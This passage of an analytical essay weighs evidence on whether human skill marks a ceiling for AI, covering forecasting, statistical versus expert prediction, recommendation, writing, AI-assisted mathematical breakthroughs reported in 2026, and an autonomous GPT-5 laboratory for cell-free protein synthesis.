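Some of the agents' errors look like poor judgement rather than bad luck. Wang and colleagues found agents trusting a social media rumour over a newer official statement, and applying a fact about one coin to a question about another. On about a quarter of the study's 287 questions, the agents, with or without searching, did worse on average than someone who always says 50%.

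Models make their strangest forecasting mistakes when growth suddenly stops. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of likely future case numbers. More capable models gave worse forecasts because they recognised exponential growth and extended it too confidently. When growth was linear before the break, more capable models did better, as usual. In a test on real prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median estimate was about seven million times too high. These errors come from faulty judgement, which might be fixable, rather than from randomness in the world.

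Small differences are hard to detect in any of these contests. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that being reasonably sure of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions. Detecting an advantage of 0.01, which may be all that separates a perfect forecaster from a good one, takes about 1,400. Samples of 54 questions or 104 matches are therefore too small to show whether AI is already slightly better than the market or slightly worse.

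Betting profits might settle the question sooner. Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. But only people whose systems won have such stories to tell, and in a market with enough gamblers, a few will always win spectacularly by luck. On the public record, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters has held so far, though it seemed much more likely to hold in 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind.

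### Expert judgement and simple formulas

Psychologists had evidence about the limits of human judgement long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts, although many did little more than add up a few facts about the person.

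*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

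Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is evidence that the experts were not near the limit, although a 10% advantage is small enough that both they and the formulas could have been. Goldberg took the diagnoses that 29 clinical psychologists had made from personality-test results, and fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. The formula used no information that the psychologist lacked and was built to reproduce his judgements, yet it was usually more accurate than he was.

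The reason is that people are inconsistent. Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 70% chance of recovering, and a doctor says 60% on half of days and 80% on the others. Her average is right, but her expected Brier score is 0.22, while a formula that always gives her average gets a better score of 0.21. If a formula based only on someone's own judgements can beat them, they are not making the best possible use of what they know.

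The gap can be much larger when a formula learns from many cases. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate letting an algorithm decide which defendants to release before trial. The algorithm could have cut what they counted as crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It is difficult to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, but if the judges had been close to the limit, the algorithm would have had much less room to improve on their decisions.

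There does seem to be a limit to how accurately some things can be predicted. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of thousands of American families. The teams had to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information, and none was very accurate. This looks like a true limit, at least for those data, but it would apply to any forecaster, human or machine. The study doesn't show that an experienced social worker would have done as well as the formula.

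Meehl noted that people keep an advantage over a formula when they know a rare, decisive fact that isn't in its short list of inputs. A formula may give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will know better. A language model can read about the broken leg and can also write and run the formula, so people are less likely to keep this advantage over AI than they were over formulas.

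### Recommending films

Recommending a film is one of Smith's examples of a task that people may already do about as well as possible. It is also one of the few matters of taste that researchers can measure, because people rate what they have watched.

Vinod Krishnan and colleagues (2008), in *Who Predicts Better?*, gave volunteers and the MovieLens recommendation system the same profiles of people's past ratings, and had both predict those people's ratings of other films. The system was more accurate on average, but a few of the volunteers beat it by a good margin. The system worked by comparing users' ratings with one another, without any understanding of films.

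In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Michael Yeomans and colleagues report that a recommendation system was better than strangers, friends and family at predicting which jokes people would find funny. Friends and family did worse even though they know far more about a person than a list of ratings shows.

Predictions of people's taste can only be so accurate, because people don't rate the same things consistently. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues (2009) had 118 people rate the same films three times, on a scale of one to five stars. The typical difference (root mean square) between two ratings of a film by the same person was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings they compared. Both of those ratings contain random error, while a recommender's prediction is compared with only one rating. If the errors are independent and of equal size,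 dividing by the square root of two gives the lowest typical error a recommender could achieve, about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

The best-known attempt to approach that floor was the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict customers' ratings. The winners in 2009 had a typical error of 0.857 stars, 10% better than the company's own system. In squared error, which is how irreducible error adds up, the winners were at 0.73 and the floor lies between 0.16 and 0.33:

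$$\frac{0.39^2}{0.857^2} \approx 0.21 \qquad \frac{0.58^2}{0.857^2} \approx 0.46$$

Noise in the ratings therefore accounted for between a fifth and a half of the winners' remaining error, and the rest was avoidable in principle. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different people and films. It still suggests that the best algorithms of 2009 had room to improve, and the average person was already less accurate than a simpler algorithm. In Smith's own example, then, there is a limit to accuracy, but people have not reached it.

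Recommending well takes more than predicting what someone will rate highly. A friend may change what someone likes by suggesting a film that nobody would have predicted, and there is no good test for that.

### Writing

Taste in writing is harder to measure because readers disagree about what is good. The usual method is a blind comparison, in which readers choose between two passages without knowing who or what wrote them.

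Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) ran one of the most careful of these, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They chose 50 acclaimed authors and had writers with elite training and leading chatbots produce short passages in each author's style. The judges were 28 of the trained writers and 131 ordinary readers. When the chatbots were given only instructions and examples, the trained writers preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 paper on the experiment.

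The researchers then trained a model further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. After this training, the expert judges preferred the AI's passage in 62% of cases.

The model that the experts rejected and the one they preferred differed mainly in that extra training. If AI had been at its limit, $81 of training would not have made the difference. The result fits Reed's explanation much better, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, and literary prizes reward other qualities.

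AI surpassed the experts at imitation, but that doesn't make it a better writer. The passages were at most a few hundred words long, so nobody had to sustain a plot, and the 50 authors had already done the harder work of inventing a style worth copying. Blind comparisons are also limited because readers can't reward quality they can't perceive, so these comparisons can show that AI has overtaken human writers but not by how much.

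### Research judgement

AI is still clearly behind people at deciding what to study and what a result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Two projects is a very small sample, and researchers may harshly judge someone else's attempt at their own question. But Epoch AI's staff saw the same pattern in their own work, where models ran the experiments but struggled to pick out the key findings.

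This does not support the ceiling hypothesis. A limit near the level of the best people would stop AI from going far beyond them, but not from reaching them. Where AI is still well below that level, something else is responsible. The most likely cause is the lack of practice that Reed describes, since feedback on a choice of research question comes slowly.

### Learning from few examples

Finding patterns in sparse data comes first on Smith's list, and ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of something close to it. Each of its environments is a small game on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels that add new rules. People who had never seen the games could solve them.

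When the test came out in March 2026, the same month as Smith's essay, every leading model scored under 1%. The scores were so low partly because the score for each level depends on the square of the ratio of a person's action count to the AI's, so a model that took ten times as many actions as the person got only 1% for that level. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test.

In about half a year, AI went from scoring almost nothing to slightly above the human baseline on a test of learning unfamiliar games. If people were close to the best possible at this, AI's progress should have slowed as it approached their level. The test can't measure how much further AI might go, because a perfect score is roughly the human level.

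However, the test measures something narrower than its reputation suggests. The model had far more training to draw on than the people did, and AI still struggled to improve with experience on Epoch's board-game test. Nobody has compared AI with people on Smith's most familiar cases, such as deciding after two meetings whether to trust someone.

### The evidence by ability

| Ability | AI compared with skilled people | Does the evidence point to a true limit? |
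|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events | about level with the best | not clearly; models still make avoidable mistakes and miss public information |
| Forecasting football matches | about level with the betting market | perhaps, but the models mostly followed the odds |
| Diagnosis and prognosis from case records | simple formulas are level or better | no; a consistent copy of an expert usually beats the expert |
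| Predicting how a person's life will turn out | no direct comparison; complex models barely beat a simple formula | yes, for the data available |
| Predicting which films someone will like | algorithms are better on average | there is a limit, but people are not at it |
| Imitating an author's style in short passages | worse with ordinary instructions, better after extra training | no |
| Judging research | worse | no; AI has not reached the human level |
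| Learning an unfamiliar game | slightly better than the human baseline | no |

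## What happened in mathematics after Smith's essay?

The best evidence from mathematics in Smith's March 2026 essay was a list of mostly obscure problems that AI had helped resolve. By the end of November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. Smith had predicted rapid progress, but he expected tireless work on dull problems to produce much of it. He rated AI's scientific reasoning as no better than "that of a fairly smart human".

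### The evidence in March

By Smith's count, mathematicians had solved about 41% of roughly 1,179 Erdős problems. AI had helped with about 100 of them since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, but it included at least two new proofs.

Tao, who started the webpage that tracks these results, described the list as a small core of problems that people badly want to solve and a long tail of obscure ones. AI was solving the easiest problems in the tail. No mathematician would go through all 1,000 problems to find the 12 easiest. Trying 20 techniques on each problem would take one person nearly 400 years at a week per attempt, and almost all of the 20,000 attempts would fail.

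Smith inferred from this that many minor results would add up. He also cited the mathematician Daniel Litt, who expected AI to make his colleagues much more productive but did not expect push-button research soon.

### From obscure problems to famous ones

Mathematicians had tried to solve Erdős problem 1196 before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so in a single run without human help. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is very large, the sum of 1/(n log n) over all numbers n in the set can't be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture as a doctoral student, had worked on this one for years.

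Since 1935, mathematicians had approached such problems by first translating them into probability. The model skipped that step and used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes, in a way that looked odd to experts. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of taste and convention.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, according to AI Beat's *Eighty Years, One Model, One New Idea*. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n, but the model found arrangements with about n to the power 1.014 pairs. It used algebraic number theory, which no mathematician had applied to the problem before.

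In July AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if the formulas stretch or shrink volumes by the same factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always undo them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a blowup. The problem is one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 for $1 million prizes, and only one of them had been solved before.

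The September proof had a weakness, though. It relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. The prize problem as written allows this, but Scientific American noted that many experts think of the problem without such a force, and might say that OpenAI had used a loophole. The objection lasted about ten weeks. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

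On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers completely solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. One paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than today's methods do. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had tried and failed to solve several of the problems in the 1990s and early 2000s, called the release arguably the "most earth-shattering event" in the history of mathematics in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026).

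Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

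The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. When x is one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. One of the October papers had proved a weaker bound, roughly x to the power 7/8. For primes below 10²⁴, that bound allows an error of about 10²¹, while the hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

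On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had worked on with Anthropic's Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several checking programs.

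Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that three days later Anthropic produced a proof that resolved a problem computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been solved and when. This avoids relying on a list of successes, which can mislead because people remember the problems that AI solved and forget the rest. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The pace rose from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

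The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how hard it is. It may also understate the earlier pace, since a problem solved in 1995 had fewer years to collect mentions as an open question. But neither weakness could account for a difference that large.

Smith had written that he would be surprised if AI did not reach superhuman reasoning in mathematics soon. If the test is solving open problems, it took less than nine months. Most forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to take much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast was still 2035 a week before the proof, and had been in the 2040s in July. He thinks many forecasters had not updated their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof within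 a 40-day window at 0.05%.

Smith also predicted that AI would "eventually" be better than Tao at mathematics. That is harder to judge because Tao solves problems that other people have posed but also chooses problems and explains results to others, and no one has compared AI with him on those last two tasks.

Smith was too cautious in other ways. He expected a flood of minor results, but AI also solved many of the problems that mathematicians cared about most. Push-button research also came sooner than Litt had expected. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

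Smith's claim that small results add up has had no real test yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but only by reducing a factor of log n to log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

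### Breadth, speed or better reasoning?

In his combination argument, Smith attributes AI's superiority to a computer's speed, memory and breadth, together with reasoning that is merely good enough. The big results vary widely in how well they fit that account.

| Result | Who or what did the work | Where the main idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | one run of one model | a route that experts had passed over since 1935 |
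| Unit distance | one model | a branch of mathematics that nobody had tried on it |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | about 10,000 agents in 88 hours | a method that two mathematicians had developed |
| Most of the October results | one agent each, for about three hours on average | mixed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge chose the setting, and Claude supplied many of the later steps |

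Navier–Stokes fits Smith's argument best, because the agents did an enormous amount of work on a human idea. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of agents took different approaches and pooled their insights. According to figures that Willison quotes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). That is very roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 700 years to read without a break. Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried in that effort, about 300 billion, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that. Scientific American reported that the method, called forcing, came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

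OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, however, puts the average for the October results at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000, too little to run thousands of agents per problem. (The weaker bound on primes was an exception and probably took much more.) OpenAI did work through a long list of problems, as Tao had suggested, but they were major open problems rather than relatively easy ones. It gave the model about 4,000 and got complete solutions to roughly 6% of them.

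Counterexamples offer another way to tell search from reasoning. A single exception disproves a claim about all numbers or all shapes, so a fast computer has an obvious advantage in disproving such claims. Proving one takes an argument that covers every case. If AI were succeeding mainly by fast searching, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results, but djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same AI share, 21%, for the October release.

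This counts against blind search but not against breadth, since a general proof can come from connecting two distant theories, and there is good evidence that some did. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from the study of dynamical systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the model had used this trick, along with two papers that developed it, on two October problems that "could not be farther apart". Similarly, the paper with the weaker bound on primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

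Other proofs are harder to explain as recombinations of ideas from the existing literature. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found that its proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thinks that such a proof may exist.

In his account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge says that his and Claude's roles changed partway through. He had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards the right version of that setting for the real problem. Then Claude "far outpaced" him. He gives the example of an older argument that settles an easier relative of the hypothesis. That argument depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested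 imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of transformations, each standing in for one extra repetition, and making the chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The timing is the best evidence that the models' reasoning improved. In March, models had already been trained on most published mathematics, and a company could run thousands of copies at once, but they were still mostly finding old answers to obscure questions. By the autumn, OpenAI had a model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). One copy of it could solve in hours what specialists had failed to solve in decades. Some of the gain may come from keeping track of a long argument, which depends partly on memory, but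 no computer in 2021 could keep track of an argument of this kind.

Smith's conclusion about mathematics therefore looks stronger than when he wrote the essay, but his explanation needs changing. Speed and breadth contributed a great deal, but AI's mathematical reasoning is now also well above that of a fairly smart person. It is still unclear whether that reasoning is better, step for step, than the best mathematician's, because nobody can test a model's reasoning separately from everything it has read.

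### What AI has not solved

Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still wholly or partly open in late November, according to Yam News: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem. AI has made progress on some of these. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (机器之心, 2026) describes two October results that cover the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula for almost all members of certain infinite families of curves. The model produced nothing worth publishing on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems it tried.

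Work on elliptic curves showed a different kind of limit. Elliptic curves are given by equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and a curve's rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). AI helped the searchers get further with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which is close to what Smith had in mind in March. The searches did not settle whether there is no maximum rank, and nobody yet knows the answer.

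Many of the new proofs are also very hard to read. In October, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results yet. Moshkovitz, who is married to him, thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Alpöge admits that his Riemann code is "full of junk" but points out that it compiles, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). His remark that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

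An unreadable proof is less worrying if a computer has checked it, since it can still be correct. But Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to make sure the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove. This is usually much easier than checking the proof. For the October result on primes, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

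### Who deserves the credit?

The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of AI's own insight if the agents took their approach from people who were close to solving the problem. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had found a blowup in the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, denied that the proof came from the pair's work and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method.

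Buckmaster also says that Bubeck would not say whether the model's training data included users' private prompts. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), OpenAI denies having seen the pair's unpublished work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but everyone agrees that humans invented forcing itself.

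Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about authorship. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). OpenAI publishes its papers under the company's name, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

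### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

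Tao (2026) had made a related point three days earlier, arguing that AI is using up a supply of good open problems that nobody can renew. New problems are easy to invent, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but hardly any would teach anyone anything. He compared this to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean.

Aaronson disagrees with those who think the companies should leave such problems alone. The Association for Human Mathematics had objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that anyone is free to solve these problems, and that nobody had explained how holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also thinks a ban could not be enforced. Even if he is right about all of this, the medallists could still be right that a solution is not the same as understanding.

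AI's solution to Erdős problem 1196 led to more understanding and to new results. Lichtman, Tao and several colleagues studied the model's proof and turned its idea into a general method. With further help from AI, they used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, give a short proof of the theorem from Lichtman's doctorate, and settle a revised version of a conjecture that specialists saw as unifying the field. Tao thought the proof had revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit.

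That took a group of experts in the subject, and they had only one proof to study, whereas the October release alone covered 372 problems. AI can also help with the reading. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the Unique Games proof was supposed to achieve, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. So the medallists' worry is mainly about how fast proofs are arriving and what companies prioritize. Much of that worry would go away if companies put as much effort into explaining proofs as into finding them. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results.

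### Why other fields may be harder

A sweep works so well in mathematics because a machine can throw out the failures. Suppose a model fully solves 234 of 4,000 problems, which is about what OpenAI reported, and writes convincing but wrong solutions to 30% of the rest, a figure invented for illustration. Readers would face 1,364 papers, only about one in six of them right, unless a reliable check covered every paper and left just the 234. OpenAI had complete Lean proofs for only 42% of its October results when Leech and colleagues examined them. By then it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

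The same check makes proofs well suited to the kind of practice Reed describes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He includes AI research, but most of the work of scientists and other professionals can't be tested as quickly or with as much certainty as a proof.

The limit that Sosin described also doesn't apply to mathematics, because a proof needs no new facts about the world. Smith groups theoretical physics and theoretical economics with mathematics, and AI may well be just as good at the derivations in those fields. But a valid theorem in economics may not describe any real economy correctly.

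## How much can AI speed up research that depends on experiments?

Most scientific research requires someone to mix chemicals, grow cells or treat patients, and then wait for the results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. Smith's main evidence that AI can speed up this kind of research too is the GPT-5 protein project, which OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

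### GPT-5 in the laboratory

The project concerned cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the contents, called lysate, which include the machinery that cells use to build proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to predict which mixture will produce the most protein for the money. The test protein glows green, so it is easy to measure.

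Alexus Smith, Edmund Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tests 78 recipes four times each, alongside controls.
2. A program rejects any design that the laboratory can't physically carry out.
3. Robots mix the ingredients and usually keep them at 30°C for 20 hours.
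4. A machine measures the glow, and software sends the results to GPT-5.
5. GPT-5 writes a notebook entry on what it has learned and designs the next plates.

The team went through six rounds in six months, and people changed the conditions along the way.

| Round | Recipes tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no data; staff adjusted some ingredients so that robots could dispense them accurately |
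| 2 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 3 | 3,586 | staff began buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got web access, a computer, fuller data and the paper describing the best existing recipe; staff improved the lysate and the DNA |
| 5 | 4,244 | little |
| 6 | 7,809 | the team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

These figures add up to about 28,000, but the paper reports a total of 29,527 for the six rounds and 36,000 for everything tested in the six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the 36,000 figure.

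The 40% cut applies to the cost of the ingredients for one gram of the test protein, which fell from $698 to $422. It leaves out wages, robots and the cost of running GPT-5. The baseline recipe comes from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026), which came out as a preprint the previous August. The team took the $698 from that group's published figures, so it is comparing results from two laboratories that each prepared their own lysate.

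The new mixture costs about 23% less per litre and yields 27% more protein. About $330 of the roughly $390 saved per litre comes from using less lysate and DNA, but Ginkgo's staff had already set those smaller amounts in the robots' standard protocol. GPT-5's main achievement was finding a mixture that still gave a high yield with those amounts. It also cut the cost of the remaining ingredients from $60 to $26 per gram.

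The results improved sharply in the fourth round, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. There is some evidence that it understood the problem. Before it was given the earlier group's paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that group's recipe relied on. Also, only two of the 480 plates had badly flawed designs, including one in which a unit conversion error left only sugar in the wells.

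OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Did this compress 150 years of work?

Smith quotes Ole Lehmann, who wrote that a researcher might test 20 to 30 combinations in a good month, while this system tested 6,000 per round. Lehmann called that roughly 150 years of laboratory work in a few weeks. But at 20 to 30 tests a month, a person would need 17 to 25 years to run 6,000. The total reaches 150 years only if all 36,000 recipes are counted at the slower pace of 20 a month, and those took six months, not a few weeks.

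The assumed human pace is also far too slow. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 recipes, three times each, in about 175 hours of laboratory work. At that rate, 36,000 recipes would take one person about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The automated laboratory was about five times as fast, though the estimate for one person excludes planning and analysis, which GPT-5 also did. Nilmani Singh and Huimin Zhao, in *Protein engineering*, trace laboratory robots back to the 1990s and note that some systems can now analyse tens of thousands of samples a day.

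The number of tests is a poor measure of discovery, because a person who can run only a few will choose them more carefully. Olsen's group began with eleven ingredients. Testing every combination of including or omitting each one would have taken 2,048 recipes, but a statistical method let the group start with 16 that varied many ingredients at once. They later used software to suggest some recipes and designed others using their own expertise. With 1,231 recipes, they reduced the cost of ingredients other than lysate and DNA to $60 per gram, from $339 for the cheapest earlier recipe they tested. GPT-5 then cut that cost from $60 to $26, using more than twenty times as many recipes. This comparison slightly understates what GPT-5 achieved, because later savings are usually harder to find and its goal was to reduce the total cost.

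Extra tests also bring diminishing returns. If someone picked recipes at random, the best of 1,231 would typically be in the top 0.08% of all possible recipes, and the best of 36,000 in the top 0.003%. The extra tests help a lot only if the very best recipes are much better than the excellent ones.

The project can't show how well GPT-5 chose its tests, because the paper reports no parallel run with a conventional search program. In the first three rounds, another language model graded the designs, but some of the best recipes came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades.

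### Why faster thinking helps only so much

Suppose that mental work, such as reading, planning and analysis, takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and that AI does it *s* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If mental work takes 60% of the time and AI does it 100 times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of its former time, which makes it about 2.46 times faster. An AI that did the mental work only ten times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 2.2, and an infinitely fast one by a factor of 2.5. Making the AI faster eventually has little effect, because nearly all of the remaining time goes to experiments.

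Theoretical physics is at one extreme, because nearly all of it is mental work. Smith cited a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and wrote that AI had shown that an interaction physicists thought impossible could happen. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studied the case in which one gluon spins one way relative to its motion and all the others spin the opposite way. The textbook argument that the probability of this is zero at the simplest level of calculation depends on choosing a convenient reference direction, which is impossible when the gluons line up in a special way.

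The physicists already suspected this and had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon formula had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas, spotted a pattern and guessed a rule for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal model then spent about 12 hours finding the same rule and proving it. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, says in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that an earlier version of ChatGPT had "just fumbled" when the group tried it the previous spring. The group needed a week to check the proof and write the paper, so the human work had become the slowest step.

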